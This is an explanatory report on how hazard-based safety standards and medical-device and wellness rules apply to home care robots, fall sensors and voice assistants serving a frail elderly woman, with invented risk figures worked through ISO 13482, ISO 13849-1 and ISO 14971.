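# Hazard-based safety standards for AI systems that monitor and act for vulnerable people

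## Hazards, ranked duties and the people who depend on the system

Safety standards are technical documents that set out how makers should keep their products from hurting people. Those relevant to care robots and home monitoring mostly share one method: list the ways the product could do harm, judge how serious each one is, and require the maker to remove it, guard against it or warn about it. The vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published to instruct the committees that write standards. For machines, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, turns the same principles into a procedure for designers.

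The method has to work in homes like that of a hypothetical 84-year-old woman who has mild dementia and lives alone. Sensors in her rooms detect falls, a speaking assistant answers her questions and can call her daughter or an ambulance, and a mobile robot with an arm helps her stand up. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), known as ISO 13482, covers robots of this kind. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to the standard from the British standards body BSI, gives getting up from a chair or out of bed as a typical task. Compliance is voluntary, though a court could use the standard as a benchmark after a serious incident.

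### From hazard to residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The robot's arm is one, because it moves and bears part of the woman's weight. While the robot stands in its dock and she sits across the room, the arm cannot hurt her. When she takes hold of it to stand, she enters a hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes a person to a hazard. Suppose the motor then loses power halfway through the lift, which ISO/IEC call the hazardous event. She drops back, misses the chair and breaks her hip, and the fracture is the harm.

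Safety standards define harm differently. Guide 51 defines it as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO's draft for machinery includes physical injury and damage to health but not damage to property or the environment. "Damage to health" can include psychological harm, but Guide 50, a companion guide on child safety (ISO/IEC, 2014), covers only bodily harm and excludes psychological harm such as intimidation. Some standards extend the definition to include harm to dignity and relationships.

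Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs. That probability depends on how often the person meets the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and whether she can avoid or limit the harm. To illustrate the last factor with invented figures, suppose she uses the arm eight times a day, or about 2,900 times a year, and the power fails in one lift in 10,000. She can then expect roughly 0.3 failures a year. A steadier person who caught the armrest nine times in ten would fall about once in 34 years. If she catches it only half the time, she would fall about once in seven years, five times as often with the same robot. Designers seldom have such figures, and ISO's draft accepts that many assessments can only be qualitative.

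Severity also depends on the person. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, grades harm on a scale from effects that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. A fall that bruises a 40-year-old woman can cause an 84-year-old woman harm near the top of that scale.

Protective measures always leave some risk, called residual risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. They discourage the word "safe" in product names, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

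### The three-step method

Both documents put the means of reducing risk in a fixed order, starting with inherently safe design. For the lifting arm, a designer could limit force and speed, round the edges, and choose a gear that locks when the power fails so that the arm does not drop her. Guards and protective devices come second, for risks that design cannot reasonably remove. For example, a sensor might detect that her grip has slipped and trigger a protective stop, which halts the robot and allows it to resume afterwards. Information for the user comes last, and includes warnings, a manual and any training.

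ISO/IEC justify the order by experience. A property of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards fail or people defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. For the same reason, a manufacturer may not substitute a warning for a design change or a guard. ISO's draft also requires designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of training and user skill when they estimate risk.

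After each measure, the designer also checks whether it has created a new hazard and, if so, adds that hazard to the list and repeats the procedure. A protective stop can create such a hazard. Stopping a factory robot's arm usually ends the danger, but here it may leave a frail woman half standing, with her weight on an arm that no longer moves. The draft comes close to this problem in its clause on emergency stops, under which designers should question whether a stop is the best solution if it would create additional hazards or cannot reduce the risk.

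### Asimov's laws and the maker's obligations

Many people's idea of a safe robot comes from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in his 1942 story "Runaround". The laws are ranked duties, meaning rules of conduct in a fixed order, where a higher rule overrides a lower one when they conflict. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

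The plot of "Runaround" depends on how the laws are ranked. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch selenium, but a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy it. *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be*, published in The Conversation, describes how the robot approaches to obey, retreats to save itself, and ends up going round in circles. The men in charge break the loop by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law and overrides everything else.

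Asimov's laws are instructions to the machine. Coyne (2015), in *The hermeneutical intractability of Asimov's three laws of robotics*, quotes the story's description of them as rules "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain". A hazard requirement instead binds the manufacturer, who must design a way to meet it and then prove that it works. ISO/IEC recommend verifiable requirements, preferably with a number, and their example is a maximum stopping distance for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h. An engineer can measure that distance on a test track, but there is no comparable test for a duty never to let a human being come to harm.

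In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) objected to the First Law mainly because it makes the robot responsible for safety, while in law the robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to supervise it. Their replacement law therefore binds humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards. They also objected that robots could not reliably recognise people or interpret a scene. That objection is weaker now because machine perception has improved a great deal since 2009, but the argument about liability doesn't depend on how well robots perceive.

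British researchers made the same objection to Asimov. A 2010 workshop backed by the research council EPSRC drew up five principles for designers and users. One is "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents" (*Principles of Robotics*, 2016), and another classes robots as products. Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the group meant the first three principles to correct Asimov's laws. The draft of ISO 12100 closely fits this view. It lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" from artificial intelligence as a cause of malfunctions, alongside software errors and a disturbed power supply.

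Hazard-based standards also contain rankings. The three steps are one, and ISO's draft also ranks designers' priorities, with the machine's safety first, then its ability to function, its usability and its cost. These rankings guide the designer's choices but don't settle what the robot does when it has to decide. A robot that acts on its own still needs a way to choose between obeying an order and avoiding a danger, and a manufacturer might well meet a hazard requirement by programming a priority into it. Ranked rules can therefore be part of a hazard-based design, as a measure that the manufacturer has to justify and test like any other.

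### Harm caused and failure to protect

The second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, matters a great deal to someone who lives alone. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", people work amid radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but ruinous to robots, and the robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues. The engineers build some robots without the inaction clause. This stops the needless rescues, but such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it can catch the weight, and then decide not to.

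The example hazards in ISO's draft include mechanical, electrical and thermal hazards, noise, vibration, radiation and poor ergonomics, but not failing to help someone in danger from another cause. A few entries come close. "Failure to stop moving parts" is an omission, but the danger comes from the machine's own movement. An alarm can count as a safety function (a function whose failure would raise the risk), but the draft refers to alarms about a fault in the machine or a change in its working conditions. The closest is a provision that people trapped by a machine should have some means of calling for help.

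A more basic problem is that the draft defines machinery as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part, and a fall sensor on a bathroom wall has neither.

Guide 51 is wider, covering products, services and systems of every kind, and its definition of a hazard does not require the source of harm to be a moving part. A committee could list "undetected fall" as a hazard and set a maximum time from fall to alarm. The general method therefore allows a duty to act, but someone has to write it in. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises makers of medical devices, says that wrong information injures nobody directly but can be part of a chain of causes that ends in harm. It finds it useful to define a hazard as any outward behaviour or failure of a device that contributes to harm. A missed alarm fits that definition, though the institute's reading does not bind anyone who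 applies a standard.

Harm that the system causes therefore needs separate treatment from failure to protect, where the system did not cause the harm but was meant to prevent or report it. Each device in the household can cause harm and can also fail to protect.

| Device | Harm the device causes | Failure to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Room sensors | A false alarm at night sends her hurrying to the door, and she trips | She falls in the bathroom and no alarm goes out |
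| Speaking assistant | It advises her to get up after a fall, and she worsens a fracture | She calls out for help and it rings nobody |
| Mobile robot | The arm pinches her hand or drops her | It stays in its dock while she struggles out of a low chair and falls |

The distinction matters because the usual remedies for a dangerous arm may not work for fall sensors. A designer can often make an arm safer by slowing it, weakening it or stopping it. Switching the arm off removes the hazard of movement altogether, but switching off the fall sensors creates a danger. Inherently safe design also cannot remove the original source of harm, since no change to a sensor will stop her from falling.

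How far a duty to protect extends depends on what the system is for. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, observes that people's understanding of safety is relative to how they characterise a robot's task, and that the exact task may be hard to identify within a complex system. If the sensors' task is to register a fall, they have done it once the signal leaves the house, but if it is to make sure the resident gets help, they have failed when the signal goes to a phone that her daughter has switched off. Both tasks are narrower than Asimov's clause, which would also require the sensors to respond to a pan burning on the stove.

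Some cases are hard to classify as either causing harm or failing to help. If the robot stops halfway through a lift, it has failed to finish helping her, but it also put her in that position, so the harm counts as harm caused. A fall that the sensors miss is harder to classify. She may lie on the floor for longer than she would have without the sensors if her daughter stopped telephoning every morning once they were installed.

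### Who counts as vulnerable

ISO/IEC define a vulnerable consumer as one at greater risk of harm because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or inability to obtain safety information. The 2014 edition of Guide 51 gave such people more weight than the previous edition did. An announcement from ANSI, the American standards institute, *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document* (2014), names persons with disabilities, the elderly and children. For systems that monitor and act, the relevant part of vulnerability is a reduced ability to notice, avoid or report a danger. Circumstances can reduce this ability just as illness can, for example when a healthy person is alone on the floor with a broken leg.

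The method provides for these users. It starts by identifying the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers the predictable behaviour of children, older people and disabled people. The difficulty comes later, when the assessor estimates whether a person can avoid harm. ISO's draft suggests considering awareness of the risk, warning signs, experience, reflexes, agility and the possibility of escape. Most of these offer little protection to the 84-year-old woman, who cannot step away from an arm that is holding her up and may read a warning label but forget it by the afternoon.

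A stop button raises a similar doubt. The draft requires it to be clearly visible, easy to identify, within reach and triggered by a single human action. To use it, she must still recognise the emergency, remember what the button does and have a hand free, though both may be on the robot. This is an inference from how the method estimates risk, and people with mild dementia differ widely in what they can manage. But an assessor who assumes she has abilities she lacks will underestimate the risk, by a factor of five in the invented figures above.

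If the woman using the system cannot avoid a harm, an honest estimate gives that harm a higher probability, and the maker has to reduce more of the risk through the machine's design. Factories can make up for weak design with training, procedures and protective equipment, but ISO/IEC note that this may not happen in a home. Her daughter may read the manual and set up the alarms, which could be enough for the sensors, but she can't help during a lift on a weekday morning when she is somewhere else.

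The method also relies on people to complain. Standards committees and designers draw on accident records, recalls and users' experience, but these sources will not include an injury if the person who was hurt does not remember it, cannot describe it, or fears that she will lose the robot or her home by complaining. Guide 51 and the draft of ISO 12100 both warn that an absence of recorded accidents does not show that the risk is low. This matters especially here, because the only trace of a pinched arm may be a bruise that the person's daughter notices at the weekend and cannot explain.

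## What the robot safety standard requires, hazard by hazard

Of the three devices in the woman's home, only the mobile robot comes under ISO 13482. For the 2014 edition, ISO defined a robot as a powered mechanism with at least two programmable axes and some autonomy, which moves within its environment to perform a task. The fall sensors on her walls and the speaking assistant on her shelf do not fit that definition. But if the robot relies on a wall sensor to work out where she is sitting, the area the sensor covers becomes part of the robot's "monitored space", which can include fixed sensors in the room. The standard does not apply when the same sensor sends an alarm to her daughter, because the robot is not involved.

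ISO sells the 79-page 2014 text for 204 Swiss francs. The free sample contains the scope, the definitions, the rules for assessing risk and most of the first hazard clause, but only the headings of later clauses. A family that wants to know in detail what it means for a robot to comply has to buy the document.

### Which robots the standard covers

The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, which contribute directly to people's quality of life outside medicine. ISO names three typical kinds:

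- A mobile servant robot travels around to handle objects or exchange information.
- A physical assistant robot adds to the user's own abilities. Some fasten to the body, as an exoskeleton does, while others, such as a powered walking aid, leave the user free to take hold and let go.
- A person carrier robot takes people to a destination.

The woman's robot drives around her flat like a servant robot and helps her up like a physical assistant, so its maker would have to work through the hazards of both types.

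The robot safety standard excludes industrial robots because they have their own standard, ISO 10218, whose second part ISO reissued as *Robotics* (2025). It also excludes toys, flying and water-borne robots, military and police robots, anything faster than 20 km/h, and robots that are medical devices. The medical exclusion matters most in a home. An arm that helps a frail person out of a chair could have the same motors and software as one that exercises a stroke patient's leg, and whether either is a medical device depends largely on the maker's stated purpose.

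ISO 13482 is a "type-C" standard, which covers a particular kind of machine. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, apply to all machinery, and type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as control systems. Where the standards differ, the type-C standard takes precedence. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A manufacturer may replace a listed measure with another if the replacement reduces the risk at least as much.

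Two technical reports help manufacturers apply the standard. ISO's *Robotics* (2019), or ISO/TR 23482-2, explains the new terms and requirements, with extra guidance for people with little experience of risk assessment. ISO's *Robotics* (2020), or ISO/TR 23482-1, describes safety tests, but each manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide which tests to run and with what settings.

That freedom can be a burden. A Japanese project led by Isamu Kajitani, and funded by AMED from 2021 to 2025, found that newcomers to the field struggle to choose safety measures product by product. Its final report, *ロボット介護機器の安全基準ガイドライン策定に関する研究開発*, says the team set numerical safety criteria and tests for functions shared by products in the same group, such as non-wearable devices that help carers move a person. The team also aimed to turn its guideline into a draft Japanese standard. Shared criteria would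 give a small company a figure to design to, though they can't cover the conditions in every home.

### The revision

The 2014 edition remains the reference for manufacturers while ISO revises it. ISO marked it for revision in July 2021, and the new project began that November, according to *Robotics* from DIN, the German standards body. National bodies voted on a draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft, ISO's *Robotics*, for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as unpublished and in the approval phase, and in August 2026 the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute still listed the 2014 edition as the published one. The details of the revision below come from the 2024 draft, which ISO warned could change.

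The draft extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots for professional and personal use, and sorts them into stationary, mobile and wearable types. ISO added clauses on cyber security, data protection and robots that use lifts, and gave wearable robots their own chapter. The 2014 edition could extend to pets and property, while the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety". The draft also no longer covers cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards.

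The draft also drops the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. The woman's robot would still qualify as a mobile service robot, since it steadies her while she stands up and then lets her walk. If a robot lifted her out of bed and carried her to the bathroom, the draft's requirements would not cover that part of its job. Another ISO working draft, *Robotics* (ISO 25874, April 2026), is unlikely to fill this gap. It covers requirements common to service and industrial robots but excludes transporting or lifting people.

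### One hazard from design to verification

Most hazard clauses in the 2014 edition begin with a general statement of the hazard, then cover the three steps in order (safe design, safeguarding and information for use), and end with verification. Battery charging is a good example because the public sample contains nearly the whole clause.

The woman's robot returns to its dock several times a day, and the dock has electrical contacts that she could touch while dusting. Under the general part of the clause, the manufacturer must protect people from accidentally touching the charging connections. The charging system must also avoid the dangers of overloading a battery or recharging a deeply discharged one.

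The next step is safe design, which requires the manufacturer to shape the contacts and plugs so that nobody can touch a live part by accident, for example by fitting caps. The voltage must conform to whichever electrical standard suits the charger and its surroundings, and the charging current must be as low as reasonably practicable. An inspector can check the voltage against a figure from the electrical standard, but for the current, the manufacturer has to argue that a lower one would have made charging too slow to be useful.

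Three safeguarding measures also apply where appropriate. The connections carry power only while the robot is attached, the charger shows its status or signals when the battery is full, and the system supervises charging automatically. These measures differ in how much they depend on the user. Cutting power to the contacts when the robot leaves protects the woman even if she has forgotten what the dock is, whereas a full-battery signal protects her only if she notices it and knows what to do.

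Under information for use, ISO requires the handbook to describe the residual risks. For the dock, one such risk might be water from a spilled vase. The woman waters the flowers, but the warning would probably reach the daughter instead.

The last part gives the methods for checking the result. ISO lists eight, lettered A to H: inspection, practical tests, measurement, observation during operation, examination of circuit diagrams, examination of software, review of the risk assessment, and examination of layout drawings and other documents. Each clause names the ones that apply. An engineer could check the dock in an afternoon by measuring its voltage, pushing a probe at the contacts and reading the circuit diagram.

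Most of the draft's general clauses follow this pattern, but several clauses in its chapter on wearable robots have no verification heading of their own, including those on physical stress and on putting the robot on and taking it off. A later chapter does cover verification in general.

ISO warns that its list of hazards is not complete and requires manufacturers to search for hazards afresh in every design. They must consider, among other things, wrong decisions by the robot, people or animals who move unexpectedly, and differences in users' "knowledge, experience and physical conditions". That phrase does not mention memory or attention, so an assessor who read it narrowly could allow for the woman's weak legs and overlook her dementia. However, the wider duty to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse should still cover her dementia.

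### Mental stress, autonomous decisions and awareness

Three of the draft's entries go beyond the usual mechanical and electrical dangers. The free text doesn't include their wording, so the descriptions below are based on headings, page numbers and the public parts of the 2014 edition.

The draft gives mental stress its own sub-clause, next to physical stress, under the heading "Stress, posture and usage", which is similar to the clause's title in the 2014 edition. By including mental stress, ISO accepts that a robot can harm people without touching them. The sub-clause begins on page 24 of the draft and the next clause on page 25, so it can't be long. It is not clear from the heading whether the sub-clause sets a limit or a test, or which kinds of stress count. Fright at a robot that comes up fast from behind would be the easiest kind to treat as a hazard, because a designer can make the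 robot approach slowly and from the front, and a tester can watch how people react. Distress that builds up over months because the robot has replaced a carer's visits would be much harder to check with the eight methods of verification.

The public text of the 2014 edition contains one firm requirement on autonomous decisions. The search for hazards must give particular attention to the uncertainty of the robot's decisions and to the dangers of wrong ones. For example, the woman's robot might wrongly decide that she wants to stand when she is reaching for a cup, or conclude too early that she has her balance and withdraw the arm.

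The draft applies the full pattern to such decisions, from safe design to verification. For her robot, safe design could take a decision away from the machine by having it start a lift only when she grips a handle. A safeguard could separately check that both her feet are on the floor. The manual could tell her daughter which chairs are too low. Verification is harder if the robot has learned from examples when to withdraw its arm. An engineer can find that rule in software made of written rules, but reading the code of a robot that learned it will not show what the robot will do in an unfamiliar living room, so verification has to rely mostly on practical tests and observation.

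The clause on decisions takes up about a page of the draft, compared with roughly eight for robot motion. Page counts are a crude measure, since the requirements for sensing, speed and force also limit the harm a bad decision can do. The clause's heading in 2014 referred to "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", and the draft drops the word "incorrect". That could extend the clause to decisions that the robot makes as its designers intended but that still hurt someone. But the draft also shortens several neighbouring headings, so this may be only an editorial change.

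The third entry's 2014 heading is "Hazards due to lack of awareness of robots by humans", and the draft again provides the full pattern. The obvious accident is a fall over a low, quiet robot in a dark hallway. Lights and sounds are the obvious remedies, and they suit a visitor who has never seen the robot. They may help the woman less, because she might hear a chime, not connect it with the robot and turn to look for the telephone. A designer could avoid relying on her awareness by keeping the robot out of the hallway at night or making it tall enough to see.

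### How reliable a safety function must be

A manufacturer that relies on the control system to keep someone safe needs to know how often that system can be allowed to fail. The draft has separate headings for severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance, and a binding annex on the performance of safety functions. Another annex gives a worked example of deriving a required performance level, from a to e, or a safety integrity level, a similar grade from another machinery standard.

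ISO adopted this approach from ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, and its sister standard IEC 62061. The best-known tool in ISO 13849-1 is the risk graph, which turns three either-or judgements into a grade. The assessor decides whether the injury would be slight (normally heals) or serious (permanent or fatal); whether exposure is rare and short, or frequent or long; and whether avoiding the harm is possible under certain conditions or scarcely possible.

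| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare and short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

For each grade, ISO 13849-1 sets a maximum probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the safety function unable to work. The last column converts this maximum into years for a robot that is switched on day and night.

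| Grade | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Equivalent to less than one in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The draft's second heading, probability of occurrence, does not exactly match the exposure parameter in the graph. The grades below follow ISO 13849-1, and the draft's own annexes could give different grades.

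### When the arm lets go

One hazard is that the arm lets go while the woman is halfway out of her chair. The draft has no single heading for this, but power failure, physical contact during interaction and force control are all relevant. The safety function is to keep holding her until she is upright or seated again.

The injury counts as serious because a broken hip at 84 often leaves lasting disability. If she has eight one-minute lifts a day, she is exposed for eight of the 1,440 minutes the robot is on, or 0.6% of the time. ISO 13849-1 lets the assessor treat exposure as rare and short if it happens no more than once every 15 minutes and takes up no more than 5% of operating time, so her lifts qualify.

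The grade then depends on whether the user could avoid injury. A steadier person of the same age, who could catch the armrest or sit back down, has a realistic chance of doing so, and the grade is c. The woman's legs are weak, her hands are on the robot and the fall takes less than a second, so she could scarcely avoid injury and the grade rises to d. If the user were 40 and likely to suffer only a bruise, the injury would count as slight and the same arm would need only grade a.

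Moving from c to d can require different hardware. Under ISO 13849-1, a single control channel with no automatic testing can reach c at best. To reach d, the designer has to add regular self-tests or a second channel, such as another brake with its own circuit. If a brake breaks while the robot is in its dock, a self-test can detect the fault before the next lift. Otherwise, the fault could go unnoticed until the brake fails while the robot is lifting her.

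The invented failure rate used earlier, one in 10,000 lifts, is about 33 failures per million hours, which meets only grade a. Grade d allows at most one failure in about 333,000 lifts.

Even so, one extra grade may not make up for her frailty. In the earlier example, she was five times as likely to fall as a steadier person with the same robot. The highest failure rate allowed at grade d is a third of that allowed at grade c. If each robot failed as often as its grade allowed, she would still fall about 1.7 times as often as the steadier person.

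Careful assessors could also disagree about the grade. One might argue that the robot operates for only two hours a day, so eight minutes is almost 7% of operating time, exposure becomes frequent, and the grade is e. Another might show that the arm is very unlikely to let go. Since 2015, ISO 13849-1 has allowed a reduction of one grade in such cases, which brings it back to c. Avoidance also requires judgement, because a woman who saves herself half the time fits neither category well. The cautious choice is "scarcely possible", but an assessor who writes "user can sit back down" gets a cheaper robot, and the mistake won't be visible in the circuit diagram.

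Performance levels apply only to control functions, so a self-locking gear does not need one. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to put safe design first, since with such a gear they do not have to prove that a brake circuit fails less than once in a century.

### How the robot stops

Sensors usually trigger a protective stop. ISO describes this stop using zones around the robot, which can grow or shrink with the robot's speed and shape. The sensors can detect a person in the monitored space. If she is in the safeguarded space, the robot must respond with a safety function, such as slowing down, changing its path or limiting its force. If she enters the protective stop space, the robot stops.

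The size of the protective stop space depends on how far the robot and the person travel before the robot stops. For example, a robot might move at 0.5 metres per second, need 0.2 seconds to detect someone and brake evenly over another 0.4 seconds. It would travel 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.1 metres while braking. ISO 13855, a standard for placing safeguards around machinery, uses an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a person walking towards the robot would cover 0.96 metres in those 0.6 seconds. The protective stop space therefore has to reach about 1.2 metres ahead of the robot.

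Those walking speeds come from factories. In both the 2014 edition and the draft, ISO adds a footnote requiring anyone who uses the figures to consider whether they suit the robot's users, especially elderly people and children. The woman walks at perhaps 0.8 metres per second, so a zone of 0.7 metres would be enough for her. A zone of 1.2 metres protects her amply, but in a narrow flat the robot would keep stopping unnecessarily. A grandchild who runs at 3 metres per second needs a zone of 2 metres.

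A robot has to touch a person to lift her, so keeping its distance cannot protect her. ISO calls this "allowed contact", and safety then depends on limiting the robot's force and speed. In 2014 there was no complete, internationally recognised set of pain and injury limits for collisions. ISO said it would include fuller data for children, elderly people and pregnant women in a future edition.

What happens to the motors during a stop also matters. IEC 60204-1, an electrical standard to which both versions of ISO 13482 refer, distinguishes three categories:

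- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The stop must be category 0 or 1, and the robot may not restart until someone deliberately resets it. A protective stop can end once the danger has passed. If the woman's cat walks in front of the robot, the robot can wait and then drive on without her doing anything. The draft also has headings for braking, for interlocks, which block starting and restarting, and for moving the robot in an emergency. The last would matter if the robot had stopped in the only doorway.

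*生活支援ロボットの安全性* (2016), a set of slides by the Japanese embedded-systems association JASA, calls for "safety that does not stop" in life-support robots (*seikatsu shien robotto*), as well as the usual safety by stopping. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 warns that robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids, can topple when they lose power. ISO is preparing a separate standard for industrial robots of this kind. After a category 2 stop, the motors in the woman's robot can still support her weight, but after a category 0 stop only the brake holds her, so it must grip without electricity.

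## Standards and laws for systems that watch and raise alarms

No robot standard covers the fall sensors or the speaking assistant when they work on their own. Which rules apply depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. If a company sells the sensors to detect falls in frail people and call for help, regulators may treat them as a medical device, and the company will usually follow ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Most of those duties no longer apply if the company sells the same sensors to track sleep or switch on the lights.

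### A missed fall under ISO 14971

ISO first published the standard in 1998, and the current edition dates from December 2019. It is voluntary, but American and European regulators accept it as a way to meet their requirements. It shares most of its vocabulary with Guide 51, and its procedure runs from the first design until well after the sale.

The manufacturer first writes down the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. For the woman's sensors, the intended use might be to detect a fall in any room and alert a named carer within two minutes. Foreseeable misuse might include hanging a towel over the bathroom sensor. Once the manufacturer has promised that the product will report falls, an unreported fall is a product failure.

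Next, the manufacturer identifies hazards. The examples in an annex to ISO 14971 include electricity and heat, as well as hazards from poor performance of functions such as alarms. This supports the Johner Institute's reading that any outward failure contributing to harm can be a hazard.

The manufacturer then estimates each risk. ISO 14971 describes how to split the probability of harm into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. With invented figures, the entry for a missed fall could look like this:

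| Step | Entry for the missed fall |
|---|---|
| Cause | She slides slowly down the bathroom wall, and the software takes the movement for sitting down |
| Hazard | No alarm after a fall |
| Hazardous situation | She is on the floor, cannot get up, and nobody knows |
| Harm | Dehydration, pressure sores, muscle breakdown or death after many hours on the floor |
| Severity | Critical |
| Chance of the hazardous situation | One fall a year that she cannot get up from, of which the sensors miss 1 in 20 |
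| Chance that it causes serious harm | 1 in 5 |
| Risk before further control | 1 in 100 a year |
| Controls | A timer calls her daughter after 90 minutes without movement in the daytime; the manual advises the family to keep telephoning every morning |
| Residual risk | 1 in 500 a year |

The harm in this entry is the harm of waiting, so a hip broken in the fall itself does not belong here.

If one woman's risk of serious harm is 1 in 100 a year, the same risk across 10,000 such homes means serious harm to about 100 people every year. The manufacturer has to compare the estimate with limits it set before the analysis. ISO 14971 does not specify those limits.

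The controls follow the usual three steps. The first is better design, which for a detector means catching more falls, for example by training the software on slow slides as well as sudden drops. The second is a protective measure, here the timer, and the third is information for safety, here the advice to the family. Suppose the improved detector still misses 1 fall in 20. The figures in the table are based on the timer catching only four in five of these missed falls, because any movement on the floor resets it. In 10,000 homes, the timer cuts the number of people seriously harmed from 100 to 20 a year, plus any who come to harm during the 90-minute wait. The table includes no reduction for the advice, since the daughter may not follow it. The timer will also call her whenever her mother takes a long nap, and the manufacturer must assess that new risk.

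ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to weigh a risk against the medical benefit if the risk is still above the limit and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further. This step needs care when the hazard is a failure to protect, because even a poor detector can look worthwhile. On the same figures, 2,000 people would be seriously harmed each year without any sensors, so a detector that missed half of all falls would still prevent 1,000 cases. But because the weighing comes only after practicable risk reduction, a manufacturer that could add a cheap timer cannot use the benefit to justify leaving it out. The same kind of weighing can also help settle conflicts between obligations, such as detecting falls in the bathroom and respecting her privacy there.

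After the sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information and correct the file when an estimate proves wrong. The sensors record every alarm they raise, including false ones, but a missed fall goes unrecorded unless somebody reports it. A manufacturer that relied on its own logs would therefore overestimate how well its product works. Field trials that measure both false alarms and missed falls are an important check on the figures in the file.

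### From the sensor to someone who can help

An alarm protects a vulnerable person only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act. IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, bases each alarm's priority on what could happen if nobody responded and how soon.

| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
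| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" means harm could develop before anyone usually has time to step in, and "prompt" means there is usually just enough time. The priority then determines the pattern of sounds and lights. This is another ranking inside a hazard-based standard, but it ranks how urgently people need to respond.

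A fall is hard to place in the table. If the woman is bleeding, the harm is immediate, but if she is bruised and cannot get up, it may take hours to develop. The sensors cannot distinguish these cases, so a cautious designer would give every fall high priority. But if many of those alarms are false, her daughter may learn to ignore them.

The bigger difficulty is that the person nearest the alarm in this home is the one who needs help, whereas a nurse in a hospital can hear the bedside monitor. For alarms sent over a network to someone elsewhere, IEC 60601-1-8 distinguishes systems that can detect a broken connection from those that only pass on information, and nobody should rely on the second kind to receive alarms. An ordinary message to the daughter's phone would be the second kind unless the maker added a way to confirm that it had arrived.

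EN 50134, a series from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, covers social alarms, which many older people use at home to call for help by pressing a pendant. The series covers the manual or automatic trigger, the unit in the home, the connection, and the centre where an operator answers and can speak to the person. It is mainly concerned with failure to protect. The woman's sensors have no such centre, so their maker could apply the parts of the series on equipment and still have no control over whether her daughter picks up. A learned detector may also miss the fall, in which case it would not trigger the rest of the chain.

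### Selling the same sensors as a wellness product

Medical regulators judge a product mainly by its maker's claims, which gives makers a reason to claim less. In the United States, the current policy is *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 6 January. It covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness, such as fitness, sleep or mental acuity. FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are medical devices, or to hold them to its rules on review before sale, manufacturing quality and injury reporting. FDA adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

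A product loses this status if its maker says it targets specific diseases, claims clinical accuracy, or includes alarms that call for specific medical action. The product may still suggest that a professional evaluation could help, as long as it names no disease, does not call the reading abnormal and does not provide continuing alerts to manage a disease. A product does not lose the status just because it alerts the family. FDA gives the example of software that records what a person eats and warns a family member about unhealthy eating, which it does not class as a device.

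Fall detection is not among FDA's examples, and it fits poorly with the wellness claims in the guidance because calling for help after an accident is not a way to maintain a healthy lifestyle. But American law defines a device largely by its role in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and other conditions, and a maker might argue that a fall is an accident rather than a condition. To avoid this argument, a maker can advertise the sensors as a way to follow daily activity and sleep, without mentioning falls. A relative must then notice signs of trouble, such as a bathroom visit that has lasted three hours.

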